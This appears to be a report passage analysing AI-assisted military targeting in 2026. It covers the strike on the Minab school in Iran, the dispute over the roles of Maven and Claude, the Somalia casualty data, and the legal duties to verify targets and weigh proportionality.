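The broad approach fits the Patriot case, where training, software and a faulty identification signal all mattered. But a commander cannot tell from a list of 17 methods which one would catch the most wrong targets per hour of staff time. A separate NATO STO symposium called for robust ways to measure human control, and its summary warned that human factors could become "the first victim of speed (again)".

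### The congressional hearing of September 2026

On September 16, 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission is a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives that cannot write legislation itself. The five witnesses included Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International.

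Human Rights Watch argued in June that automation bias and opaque software weaken an officer's ability to apply the law, and that statistical inference is replacing judgements the law expects people to make. It fears that the standard of civilian protection will gradually fall as states get used to treating probabilities as legal assessments.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) listed no witnesses from the Pentagon, so the military's side has to come from statements made elsewhere. Admiral Cooper gave his assurance about human decisions in March, in remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast. In written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in May, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, said the Iran campaign was proving the power of AI-enabled warfare, and that the question was no longer "whether it works" but how to extend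 it to more than three million users.

Two retired generals have made a more careful case for using AI in targeting. General Joseph Votel, who once led Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can search data much faster than people. Lieutenant General David Deptula, the main planner of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, said the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI controlling it.

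Cooper's assurance does not answer the critics, who accept that a person gives the order but doubt that the person can check the target. Deptula's distinction does not answer them either if reviewers almost never refuse. The military has stronger evidence in the cadet study and the *Vincennes*. The study suggests that trained people resist bad advice better than the public does, and on the *Vincennes* people made a fatal mistake despite correct data from the machine. The critics cannot say how often American officers approve a wrong target on a machine's advice. The Pentagon could find out by planting errors in its exercises. It could then publish the share that reviewers caught, how long they took, and how often they rejected good targets.

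## The strike on the school in Minab

American officers approved at least one badly wrong target in 2026. On the morning of February 28, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a southern town near the Strait of Hormuz, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US target records still listed the building as part of a neighbouring naval base run by the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

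The evidence that the missiles were American is public. The research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking beside the school, and ProPublica notes that no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks. Information about how the building became a target comes mostly from anonymous officials, some of whom described an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. The evidence about AI's role is the weakest and consists of leaks and inference.

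### A school on a former base

The building used to belong to the base next door. Iran fenced it off and turned it into a school more than a decade ago, according to the AP news agency's reconstruction of the strike from images, video and interviews. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers and others came from local families.

The changes were visible from above. A Washington Post analysis printed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school's separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, and in 2022 new walls separated a medical clinic from the buildings around it.

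An analyst who compared images from before and after 2016 would have seen that the layout had changed, but perhaps not that the building had become a school. An internet search could have shown that. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, that Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings.

### A note outside the target database

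One American analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. A US official told AP that word of the discovery did not spread far enough among intelligence and military staffs, and that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

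The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, runs the database, called MIDB. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. The Minab entry was one case of a known problem. In the mid-2010s some target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed to long-standing defects in the system.

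Staff reviewed the building several times after it became a school, and nobody corrected the entry. Senator Kaine, a Democrat, complained in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the military kept revalidating the school as a target (Kaine, 2026). A link between the two systems would have shown the 2019 note to every later reviewer. A simpler rule requiring whoever manages a target entry to answer an analyst who disputes it might also have worked. Kaine asked what formal procedure exists for such disputes.

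### Old images and bypassed warnings

According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the separate entrances and the play area were already there, so their age cannot fully explain the error. Either someone misread the images, or no one looked closely because the record already described the site as military.

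A newer image would have made the mistake easier to notice. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026) describes a satellite image from December 1, 2025, three months before the strike. The image shows the walled-off school with people in front of it, and what looks like fresh paint on the grounds and walls.

The strike was almost certainly planned, with the site chosen in advance. Former military leaders told Albergotti that US Central Command keeps a target list for Iran, compiled over decades and scrutinised by military lawyers. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, people review the targets again. If something seems odd, they normally ask for computer vision software to compare new and old images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. This process is weak because the software examines a site only after a person becomes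 suspicious, and a reviewer with an outdated file has little reason to suspect a problem.

Senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and called for staff to reverify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

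If the sources are right, commanders overrode an existing check, and this was the most damaging failure in the sequence. Showing reviewers the age of the data is therefore not enough, because they can still proceed. A system that blocked any strike on an expired entry until somebody had examined new evidence would have been harder to ignore, though it would also have reduced the number of targets available on the first day.

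Commanders can also ask intelligence agencies to vet a target, but they don't have to. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting. Vetting would have helped only if the vetting agency had looked beyond the DIA entry.

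The no-strike list should have been another safeguard. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon from 2024, told AP that officials there knew the list was out of date. Nobody has said publicly whether it included the school. If it did, staff missed or ignored the listing. If it did not, checking the list would not have alerted them to the school. The second possibility fits better with the claim that target developers did not know about the school.

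### Coordinates and missiles

Central Command fired on coordinates from the DIA database, according to a New York Times account of the preliminary findings summarised in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Checking the coordinates against the building in the file would have found no error. Mistaking the school for a military building would also have distorted the estimate of civilian harm, since planners would have expected to find military personnel inside.

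February 28 was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. After bombs began falling on Tehran around 9:40, school staff in Minab phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. One father collected his 10-year-old son, set off for the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later. Munitions struck at least five buildings in the compound. Crust News says two Tomahawks hit the school, but AP could not verify the number.

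The sky was clear, so an image taken that morning might have shown children outside. A staff about to strike more than 1,000 targets in a day would have needed many people or a lot of software to recheck every site.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the target, and rejected the explanation that a missile meant for the base had strayed. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's finding that the United States acted "wilfully", which the mission defined as recklessness. The mission accused the military of aiming at the building without properly checking what it was, a finding that did not require anyone to have known there were children inside.

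### The death toll

Crust News reports that the Minab prosecutor's final count is 156. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) gives 156 as the UN mission's minimum. AP reports the count by Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians and spent months identifying victims from public information. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* reports the higher figure from Iran's UN ambassador.

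| Source | Dead | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Local hospital doctors, first day | At least 108 | Probably an undercount, the doctors warned |
| Minab prosecutor | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child |
| UN mission | At least 156 | Mostly children |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 157 people identified, including 123 children aged 13 or younger |
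| Iran's UN ambassador | At least 175 | Mostly young children |
| Iranian state media, according to CNN | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |

The prosecutor and Airwars give the most detailed counts, which nearly agree. The figure of 182 may be a misunderstanding, because AP gives 168 as state media's total for everyone killed. Foreign reporters could not visit the site freely, and AP says families feared retribution for speaking out.

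### The dispute over AI's part

In the days after the strike, critics suggested that Claude, the language model inside the Maven Smart System, had picked the school. The idea gained support because Anthropic and the Pentagon were quarrelling in public over the model's use, and journalists had recently reported its role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Decoder also reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the war's first day, but even if that number is right, it does not show that the school was among them. The building had been on American target lists for years, so it could have been on them without Claude.

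Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who build target lists. He also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than human staffs do. Later leaks about the 2019 note support his account of the human failure, but his claim about AI is more doubtful. Software can detect a new wall only if somebody directs it to the site, and can find a business listing only if somebody has connected it to one. The military's problem was that its systems did not share the information they held.

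In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026), a law professor at the University of Richmond, thinks that debating the software distracts from the Pentagon, which chose how to use it. She points to two American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and another that killed ten civilians in 2021. In both, she writes, people read ambiguous information as proof that they had a legitimate target. If the public blames AI for Minab, the Pentagon can replace the software without fixing the process that failed.

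Crootof does not rule out a role for AI, however. She thinks bad data fed into a target-selection system probably led to the strike, and that AI produces bad results from such data at "unprecedented speed and scale". If software contributed to the strike, this seems the most likely way. With Maven, an old entry reaches the missile crew sooner, and fewer people have a chance to question it. A force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day will also get further down its list, to entries a slower staff might not have reached.

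However, more time with the same record would probably have led reviewers to the same answer, because they had repeatedly approved the building in the years before the war, when they were not rushing to fill a list of first-day targets. Speed did harm only if a slower staff would have looked at something new, such as the December image. Commanders in a hurry could also have bypassed a warning in a paper file.

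In September 2026, officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, according to Erfan (2026). The partisan newsletter's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates the finding, because AI was one of four factors. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Ukrainian outlet's account of the same investigation, identifies the AI system as Maven.

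Bloomberg's report is the strongest evidence so far that AI played some part, since the officials had worked on the inquiry and earlier writers mostly had no inside knowledge. But it is still a leak, and officials might prefer to blame a program rather than the commanders who approved the target. "Overreliance" could also mean several things. Officers may have assumed that whatever appeared in Maven had already been checked, or the software may have replaced a review that analysts used to do, as Erfan describes when he writes of work that once took them hours. Neither would mean that AI chose the school. The investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, so the full report may explain what those officers relied on.

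Some targeting specialists draw the opposite lesson and want more AI. They told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target entries with public services such as Google Maps and send discrepancies to a person. The idea is sensible and would probably have worked at Minab, given how much public information there was. But it would add another alert, and commanders had reportedly bypassed the existing ones. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying career field and said that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do the work.

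### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

After a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, the Pentagon hired about 166 people to work on it, Crootof writes. It had a practical reason as well as a moral one, because hitting a misidentified target wastes a strike. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

Under Hegseth, the department eliminated the positions and closed the new institutions, according to Crootof. AP says he sharply cut the main office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Bryant says the cuts stopped the center's work on updating the no-strike lists. ScheerPost's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Inspector General raised concerns about the department's civilian-harm duties in a May 2026 report, and that lawmakers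 argued the department no longer had the "personnel and capabilities" to meet them.

The bad entry was already years old when Congress ordered the office's creation in late 2022, so the cuts did not create it. The no-strike list was also out of date while the office was at work. Critics can fairly claim only that the cuts removed a chance to catch the error. We can only guess whether the staff would have reached one building in Minab by February 2026, although a school beside a military base is an obvious place to start.

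### An unpublished inquiry

The military finished the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week, and they pointed to a US strike, Cohen reports. In March, an official who was not authorised to speak told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). Hegseth announced a formal investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command.

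The general submitted a report in April, according to members of Congress, and Central Command then held on to it. Sources told CNN that nobody had ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant intelligence. One source accused the command of blocking anyone from looking into the strike. Another US official said the investigation was meant to replace that stage, and blamed the delay on long-standing failures at several layers of the system. Both explanations could be partly true. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for the 2021 strike in Kabul and give details of it.

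Congress has tried to force publication. In June a Senate defence bill proposed withholding much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until he delivered the report, according to WOKV. In July about two dozen Senate Democrats demanded the complete investigation and an unclassified version for the public. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told AP that he expected a full report.

On October 15, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. Crust News, which summarised the story the next day, adds that the State Department had dismissed the UN mission's report as not credible. By then the administration had neither published its own findings nor formally accepted responsibility. President Trump blamed Iran in March, said in June that "mistakes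 are made", and soon afterwards told reporters, "I don’t think it was us." In July he told Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike, but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

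## Whether AI targeting has reduced civilian harm

Minab was one strike in a campaign that hit more than 13,000 targets, so it cannot show whether AI makes strikes safer or more dangerous on average. Supporters say AI makes strikes more precise. A Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). Critics say AI mainly increases the number of strikes. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, made a similar point approvingly when he predicted that people would remember the Iran war as the first large operation that AI had made "substantially more productive", according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026).

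### How both claims can be true

The number of civilians killed equals the number of strikes times the average civilian deaths per strike. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes a month and kills 40 civilians, or 0.4 per strike. New software halves that rate to 0.2, but it also finds targets so quickly that the force carries out 300 strikes a month. The force then kills 60 civilians a month, 50% more than before. With three times as many strikes, civilian deaths per strike would have to fall by two thirds to keep the total at 40.

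The average can also hide what the software does. In this second invented case, the force uses its new capacity to attack places it knows less about:

| Strikes in a month | Number | Civilian deaths per strike | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: well-documented targets | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| After: well-documented targets | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
| After: additional, less familiar targets | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
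| After: all targets | 300 | 0.4 | 120 |

The software has halved the deaths in strikes that the force would have carried out anyway. But the force now carries out three times as many strikes, and the average number of deaths per strike is the same as before, so total deaths have tripled. The additional targets may well be worse ones. For example, lowering the cut-off for a list of suspected fighters adds people who are less likely to be fighters.

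Supporters can reply that some of the additional strikes destroy launchers that would have killed civilians elsewhere, or shorten the war. Those benefits should be counted, but prevented deaths are even harder to count than actual ones. In a similar debate over Gaza, the Israeli army says its systems improve precision, while Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* links them to faster killing.

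### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, looked for an effect in data from Somalia. Airwars, which also counted the dead in Minab, has tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007. Manson's book dates Maven's arrival at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed, to December 2017. The study compares the two years before that month with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, from which the last row follows:

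| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

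Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven caused the increase, and Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed. The most important was a rule change in March 2017, when President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that commanders could now attack anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whether or not the person posed a threat to the United States, and that fewer agencies had to vet a strike. Donald Bolduc, the general who led US special operations in Africa at the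 time, told The Intercept that the burden of proof "changed dramatically" and that his forces carried out strikes they would previously have ruled out.

The increase in strikes also began before Maven arrived. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than three times the previous year's number, according to its article archived in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*. Maven was in Somalia for only the last weeks of that year.

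The study's "before" period therefore combines about 15 months under the old rules with nine under the new ones. A fairer test would compare those nine months with the period after Maven's arrival, since the looser rules applied to both. Civilians died in those nine months. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) includes a case from October 2017 and another from November 12, when a strike killed three men who had gone out to work in the fields, one of them a father of 13. According to The Intercept (2019), Amnesty blames the broader mandate for creating the conditions in which such incidents happen. But nine months contain few strikes, so even this comparison might be inconclusive.

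Later years also suggest that the president's policy matters more than the software. President Biden ordered 51 strikes in Somalia in four years, and Trump ordered at least 96 in 2025 alone, according to figures in Common Dreams. Maven was already spreading through the US military under Biden. AI may still make a large campaign easier to carry out once a president wants one.

Chance could also explain part of the result. About nine of the 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of the 153 (one in five) were harmful. If the true rate of harmful strikes had not changed, a gap this large in either direction would still appear roughly one time in four. Nobody outside the military knows how many of the 153 strikes involved Maven. If only 15 did, and the software halved the deaths in those, it would have saved about four lives, too few to notice in a total of 79.

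### Who counts the dead

The casualty figures also have problems. The study's two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page covering nearly 19 years, gives a minimum of only 91. That minimum includes only deaths that US forces have confirmed or for which Airwars rates the reporting as "fair", which requires at least two credible sources. The study probably also includes weaker reports. If local media reported more deaths as the war drew more attention, some of the rise would reflect better coverage.

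Official casualty figures are a poor measure of civilian harm. By February 2020, US Africa Command had admitted to two civilian deaths in Somalia, a woman and a child, while Airwars estimated 71 to 139. Both died in a strike that the command first said had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, and it took a year to correct this. Researchers from the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School found that the command had assessed 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 without interviewing any civilian witnesses. The command told The Intercept that it lacked access to al-Shabaab's strongholds and could assess claims in other ways. *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025.

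A military that rarely checks whether its strikes killed civilians will record few civilian deaths, whether or not it uses AI, so a low count is not evidence that its targeting software is precise.

The Somali data is also of little use for judging today's Maven. The first models often failed in new terrain, and Somalia was partly a testing ground. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

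### The vehicle outside Baghdadi's compound

A strike in Syria shows how better detection can lead to more harm. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most US surveillance focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

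Barakat, a 35-year-old father of five, later told the US broadcaster NPR that he was in the vehicle with two friends, on the way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book, and Shabibi connected Manson's account with Barakat's.

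If the two accounts describe the same vehicle, the software correctly detected it and the human observers missed it, and a test of the detector would score them that way. The fatal error was judging the people inside to be a threat. Without Maven, the commander might never have known about the vehicle, and the two men would probably have got home.

The commander had reason to worry, because he had troops on the ground and a vehicle near the compound could have been bringing fighters to defend it. If it had been, detecting it would have saved American lives. Maven alerted him to the vehicle but did not help him work out who was inside, and he had little time to find out by other means.

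### Software that looks for civilians

The case that AI can protect civilians starts from the causes of past mistakes. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) draws on thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify problems that software might solve. In one, a pilot had correct information about a threat but connected it with the wrong location and attacked civilians and friendly forces. Software could compare the location in the pilot's sights with the reported positions of the threat and friendly units, and warn the pilot of any discrepancy.

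A second use is flagging protected sites. A program can compare targets with public maps, as some specialists suggested after Minab, and search recent images for a red cross or red crescent on a roof. A low threshold for flagging is best, since an analyst can check a false alarm in a few minutes, while a missed emblem can lead to a strike on a hospital. But many clinics have no emblem, and an enemy who learns that the software flags marked buildings as protected may paint emblems on his own buildings. There is also no clear standard for measuring compliance, according to a Just Security article on AI targeting and protected emblems.

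Software could also watch for civilians who enter a target area after the staff has estimated the harm. Suppose the staff assumed the road by the warehouse would be empty. A program compares live video with the images used for the estimate, detects six people getting off a bus, and alerts the crew. This works only if a camera is watching and the people are in the open, so the program may detect nine in ten pedestrians and still miss an entire family indoors. The crew also needs time to act on the alert. A cruise missile fired from 800 kilometres away flies for nearly an hour, and an alert after launch helps only if the crew can redirect it.

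A model might improve damage estimates by predicting how many people are inside a type of building at a given hour, but its errors will go unnoticed and uncorrected unless someone investigates the strikes afterward. If a military staff had forecast no civilian deaths in each of 200 night strikes on houses, and investigators later found civilian deaths in 30 of them, the staff would learn that its forecasts were wrong 15% of the time.

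Unlike target lists, which give people reasons to strike, all of these tools give them reasons to delay or cancel a strike. But if a commander accepts a fixed number of expected deaths each week, lower estimates for each strike will let him approve more strikes, which can offset the reduction in harm. Alerts also do not protect civilians if commanders dismiss them, as they reportedly did before Minab.

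Palantir has begun to sell civilian protection as a benefit in its own right. On November 18, 2026, the day the Somalia study came out, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described this focus as a response to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington. The tools could be useful even if the motive is political, but to judge them a buyer would need to know how many past strikes that killed civilians the software would have flagged, and how many false alarms it would have raised. The well-known figures for Maven measure speed, staff numbers and detection, but not either of these.

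Some supporters of AI targeting agree that the important results are missing. In *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, Ben Van Roo argues that AI's precision will save lives but that nobody is measuring it. He compares Minab to a crash in which a human driver runs a red light and hits a self-driving Tesla, and journalists blame the Tesla. Researchers can compare self-driving cars with human drivers because people record crashes and the distances driven, but the public has no reliable count of deaths from strikes and no record of when the software was in use.

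### Data that would settle the question

The first requirement is a record of what AI did in each strike. "AI was used" is too vague, because it would also cover software that scheduled a tanker aircraft, which has little bearing on civilian harm. The record should show whether software detected the target, nominated it, chose the weapon or estimated the harm, which version was used, and what people changed. The US military appears not to keep such records. It could not say whether AI had contributed to what may be the first civilian death it has officially accepted in an AI-assisted strike, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

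Investigators would then have to count the dead with equal care after every strike, by visiting sites and interviewing witnesses where they can. A study of 228 official US investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria found that only 16% included a site inspection. The Pentagon can account for deaths when Congress requires a report. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes one such report, in which the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians. Adding a column on AI use would be a small change if the military kept the data.

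The hardest part of measuring whether AI targeting reduces civilian harm is comparing strikes with and without the software, under the same rules and against similar targets. If one strike in seven harms civilians and a tool halves that rate, researchers would need about 290 strikes with the tool and 290 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Somalia's 217 strikes are too few. The Iran war had more than enough strikes, but *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes there, which leaves hardly any without it for comparison.

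To test a protective tool such as an alert, the military could introduce it first in randomly chosen units, while all units kept their existing safeguards. Without waiting for another war, it could also run the software on stored video from past strikes, including those known to have killed civilians, and count how often it would have warned the crew in time. Hudson wants a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after any strike that does grave harm to civilians. Each audit would add a well-investigated strike to these test cases, but the military would also need to investigate a random sample of strikes that appeared to harm no civilians, to find deaths that both its people and its software had missed.

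## Legal duties and moral arguments about who decides

Even complete casualty records would not settle whether a particular strike was lawful, or whether a person should have decided differently. As the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in its *Frequently asked questions*, the law of armed conflict applies to all means and methods of warfare, including those that use AI. The main treaty on attacks, the First Additional Protocol of 1977, is older than any of this software. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but its duty to verify targets is probably also customary law, which would bind them anyway.

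### Verifying a target and resolving doubt

The Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides verification into stages. People decide which kinds of person or object they may lawfully attack, choose a method and a set of features for recognising them, classify each case, and then locate the target. He argues that the duty covers every stage, because a mistake at any of them can kill civilians. In his example, a military staff carefully establishes that a factory is a military objective, then orders pilots to bomb from too high to distinguish it from similar-looking civilian factories.

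On this reading, the duty to verify also covers decisions made long before an officer sees a recommendation, such as which features and cut-off the software uses. If a person is a lawful target because he carries munitions for an armed group, software that detects him carrying them relies on the legally relevant fact. A uniform is a proxy for membership of an army, though usually a good one. Frequent changes of phone are a weak proxy, and a scoring model combines many weak proxies. A looser cut-off flags more fighters but also more civilians, so the first precaution Wolf proposes is to measure what share of the people flagged are civilians. If that share is extremely high and reviewers do not correct it, the method may be indiscriminate, which the law forbids whatever the military benefit.

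The Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one, and a similar presumption protects homes, schools and places of worship. Under the US Defense Department's manual, revised in 2023, forces must likewise presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Britain applies the presumption only when "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment. None of these texts expresses the threshold of doubt as a percentage.

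Suppose a sample check finds that 90% of the names on a list are fighters. If an officer approves a strike on a man on the list, knowing nothing else about him, there is a one-in-ten chance that he is a civilian. Lawyers could argue over whether that counts as doubt, but she has hardly verified the man, because all her evidence is about the list. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* argues that relying on a single software output to identify a lawful target is unlikely to meet the duty to verify targets. The ICRC does not object to computer analysis as such. Commanders have to assess information from all available sources, and well-designed software may help them.

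### Whether harm is "excessive"

Software can estimate how many people a bomb would kill, but proportionality also requires judging whether that harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose a strike on the warehouse would probably kill five civilians. If the building holds missiles that the enemy will fire at the port tonight, a commander might reasonably go ahead. If it holds spare tyres for the missile trucks, the same five deaths would be much harder to justify.

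Two strikes with the same expected death toll can also differ in an important way. A strike that is certain to kill five people and one with a 1% chance of killing 500 both have an expected toll of five, and the law has no formula for comparing them.

Commanders need estimates of civilian deaths. Without one, a judgement about proportionality may be a guess that favours the mission, and investigators would have little to check it against. The dispute is over how staffs use the estimate. The United States and some allies used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". If a strike's expected civilian deaths exceeded that number, a more senior officer had to approve it. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, worries that such thresholds turn a judgement about one strike into a calculation. She also warns of anchoring, in which a commander who sees a machine's estimate first adjusts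 too little when new information arrives. She presents this as a risk, not as an effect researchers have measured in commanders.

A threshold for expected civilian deaths can protect civilians if it only determines who must decide on a strike. A threshold of zero, for example, sends every strike expected to kill a civilian to a senior officer. The thresholds of 15 or 20 deaths that Israeli officers described are more troubling if staff treated them as permission to strike, because then nobody weighed the importance of a particular fighter against the lives of the family in his house.

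### When more checking is feasible

A "feasible" precaution is one that is practicable in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf concludes that a force must take a precaution when the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff or missed targets. Suppose a slower model would halve the share of civilians among 1,000 people flagged. It would keep 100 civilians off the list if that share were 20%, but only five if it were 1%. The larger reduction would justify a much longer delay.

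Human Rights Watch argues that this reasoning should not excuse poor checks when a force lacks time because it chose a fast, AI-enabled method. The argument is weaker when an enemy launcher is about to fire, because the enemy has set the deadline. It is much stronger for the first day of the Iran war, because the United States chose the date and had kept a target list for decades.

*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites further evidence that better checks were feasible before the strike on the school in Minab. In a Sky documentary, a former US intelligence analyst said internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that facility records went unreviewed for years and leaders accepted this. If he is right, the military did not follow its own rules for checking targets.

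Software can also make more checks feasible. If a program can compare 1,000 target coordinates with public maps in minutes, a force with the program will struggle to justify skipping the comparison. Marta Bo, a researcher in international law, makes a similar argument in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). She writes that targeting platforms let planners choose their datasets and can flag old data. If the planners of the Minab strike used such a platform and failed to set it up properly, she would consider that a breach of the duty to take precautions.

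### The reasonable commander

Courts judge commanders by what they could reasonably have expected at the time, even if they turn out to be wrong. After the Second World War, a US tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic for devastating northern Norway during a retreat in which he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. The judges concluded that the destruction had not been necessary, but acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly judged that it was. But an honest judgment is not always enough. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what "a reasonably well-informed person" making reasonable use of the available information would have expected.

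Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, recommend that Denmark use more AI in its military headquarters. They regard decision-support software as one tool among many, and note that officers and legal advisers still assess each attack. But they hold that a commander must stop using a system as soon as there is reasonable doubt about its reliability. They therefore want Danish commanders to receive information about a system's training, testing and risks, which is a demanding condition. A commander who has never seen an error rate for the warehouse detector, for example, can hardly make reasonable use of its score.

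They expect accurate software to raise the standard because people will demand more certainty, and this might make commanders too cautious. Woodcock and Dorsey fear the opposite, that if every staff works at high speed, the "reasonable" commander may come to mean one who checks very little. Courts have had few chances to settle this because targeting errors rarely reach them.

### Whether the software needs a weapons review

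Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to check whether using a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law. Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the duty applies in peacetime as well as in war. A new missile clearly needs a review, but states have not agreed on whether a program that recommends targets needs one.

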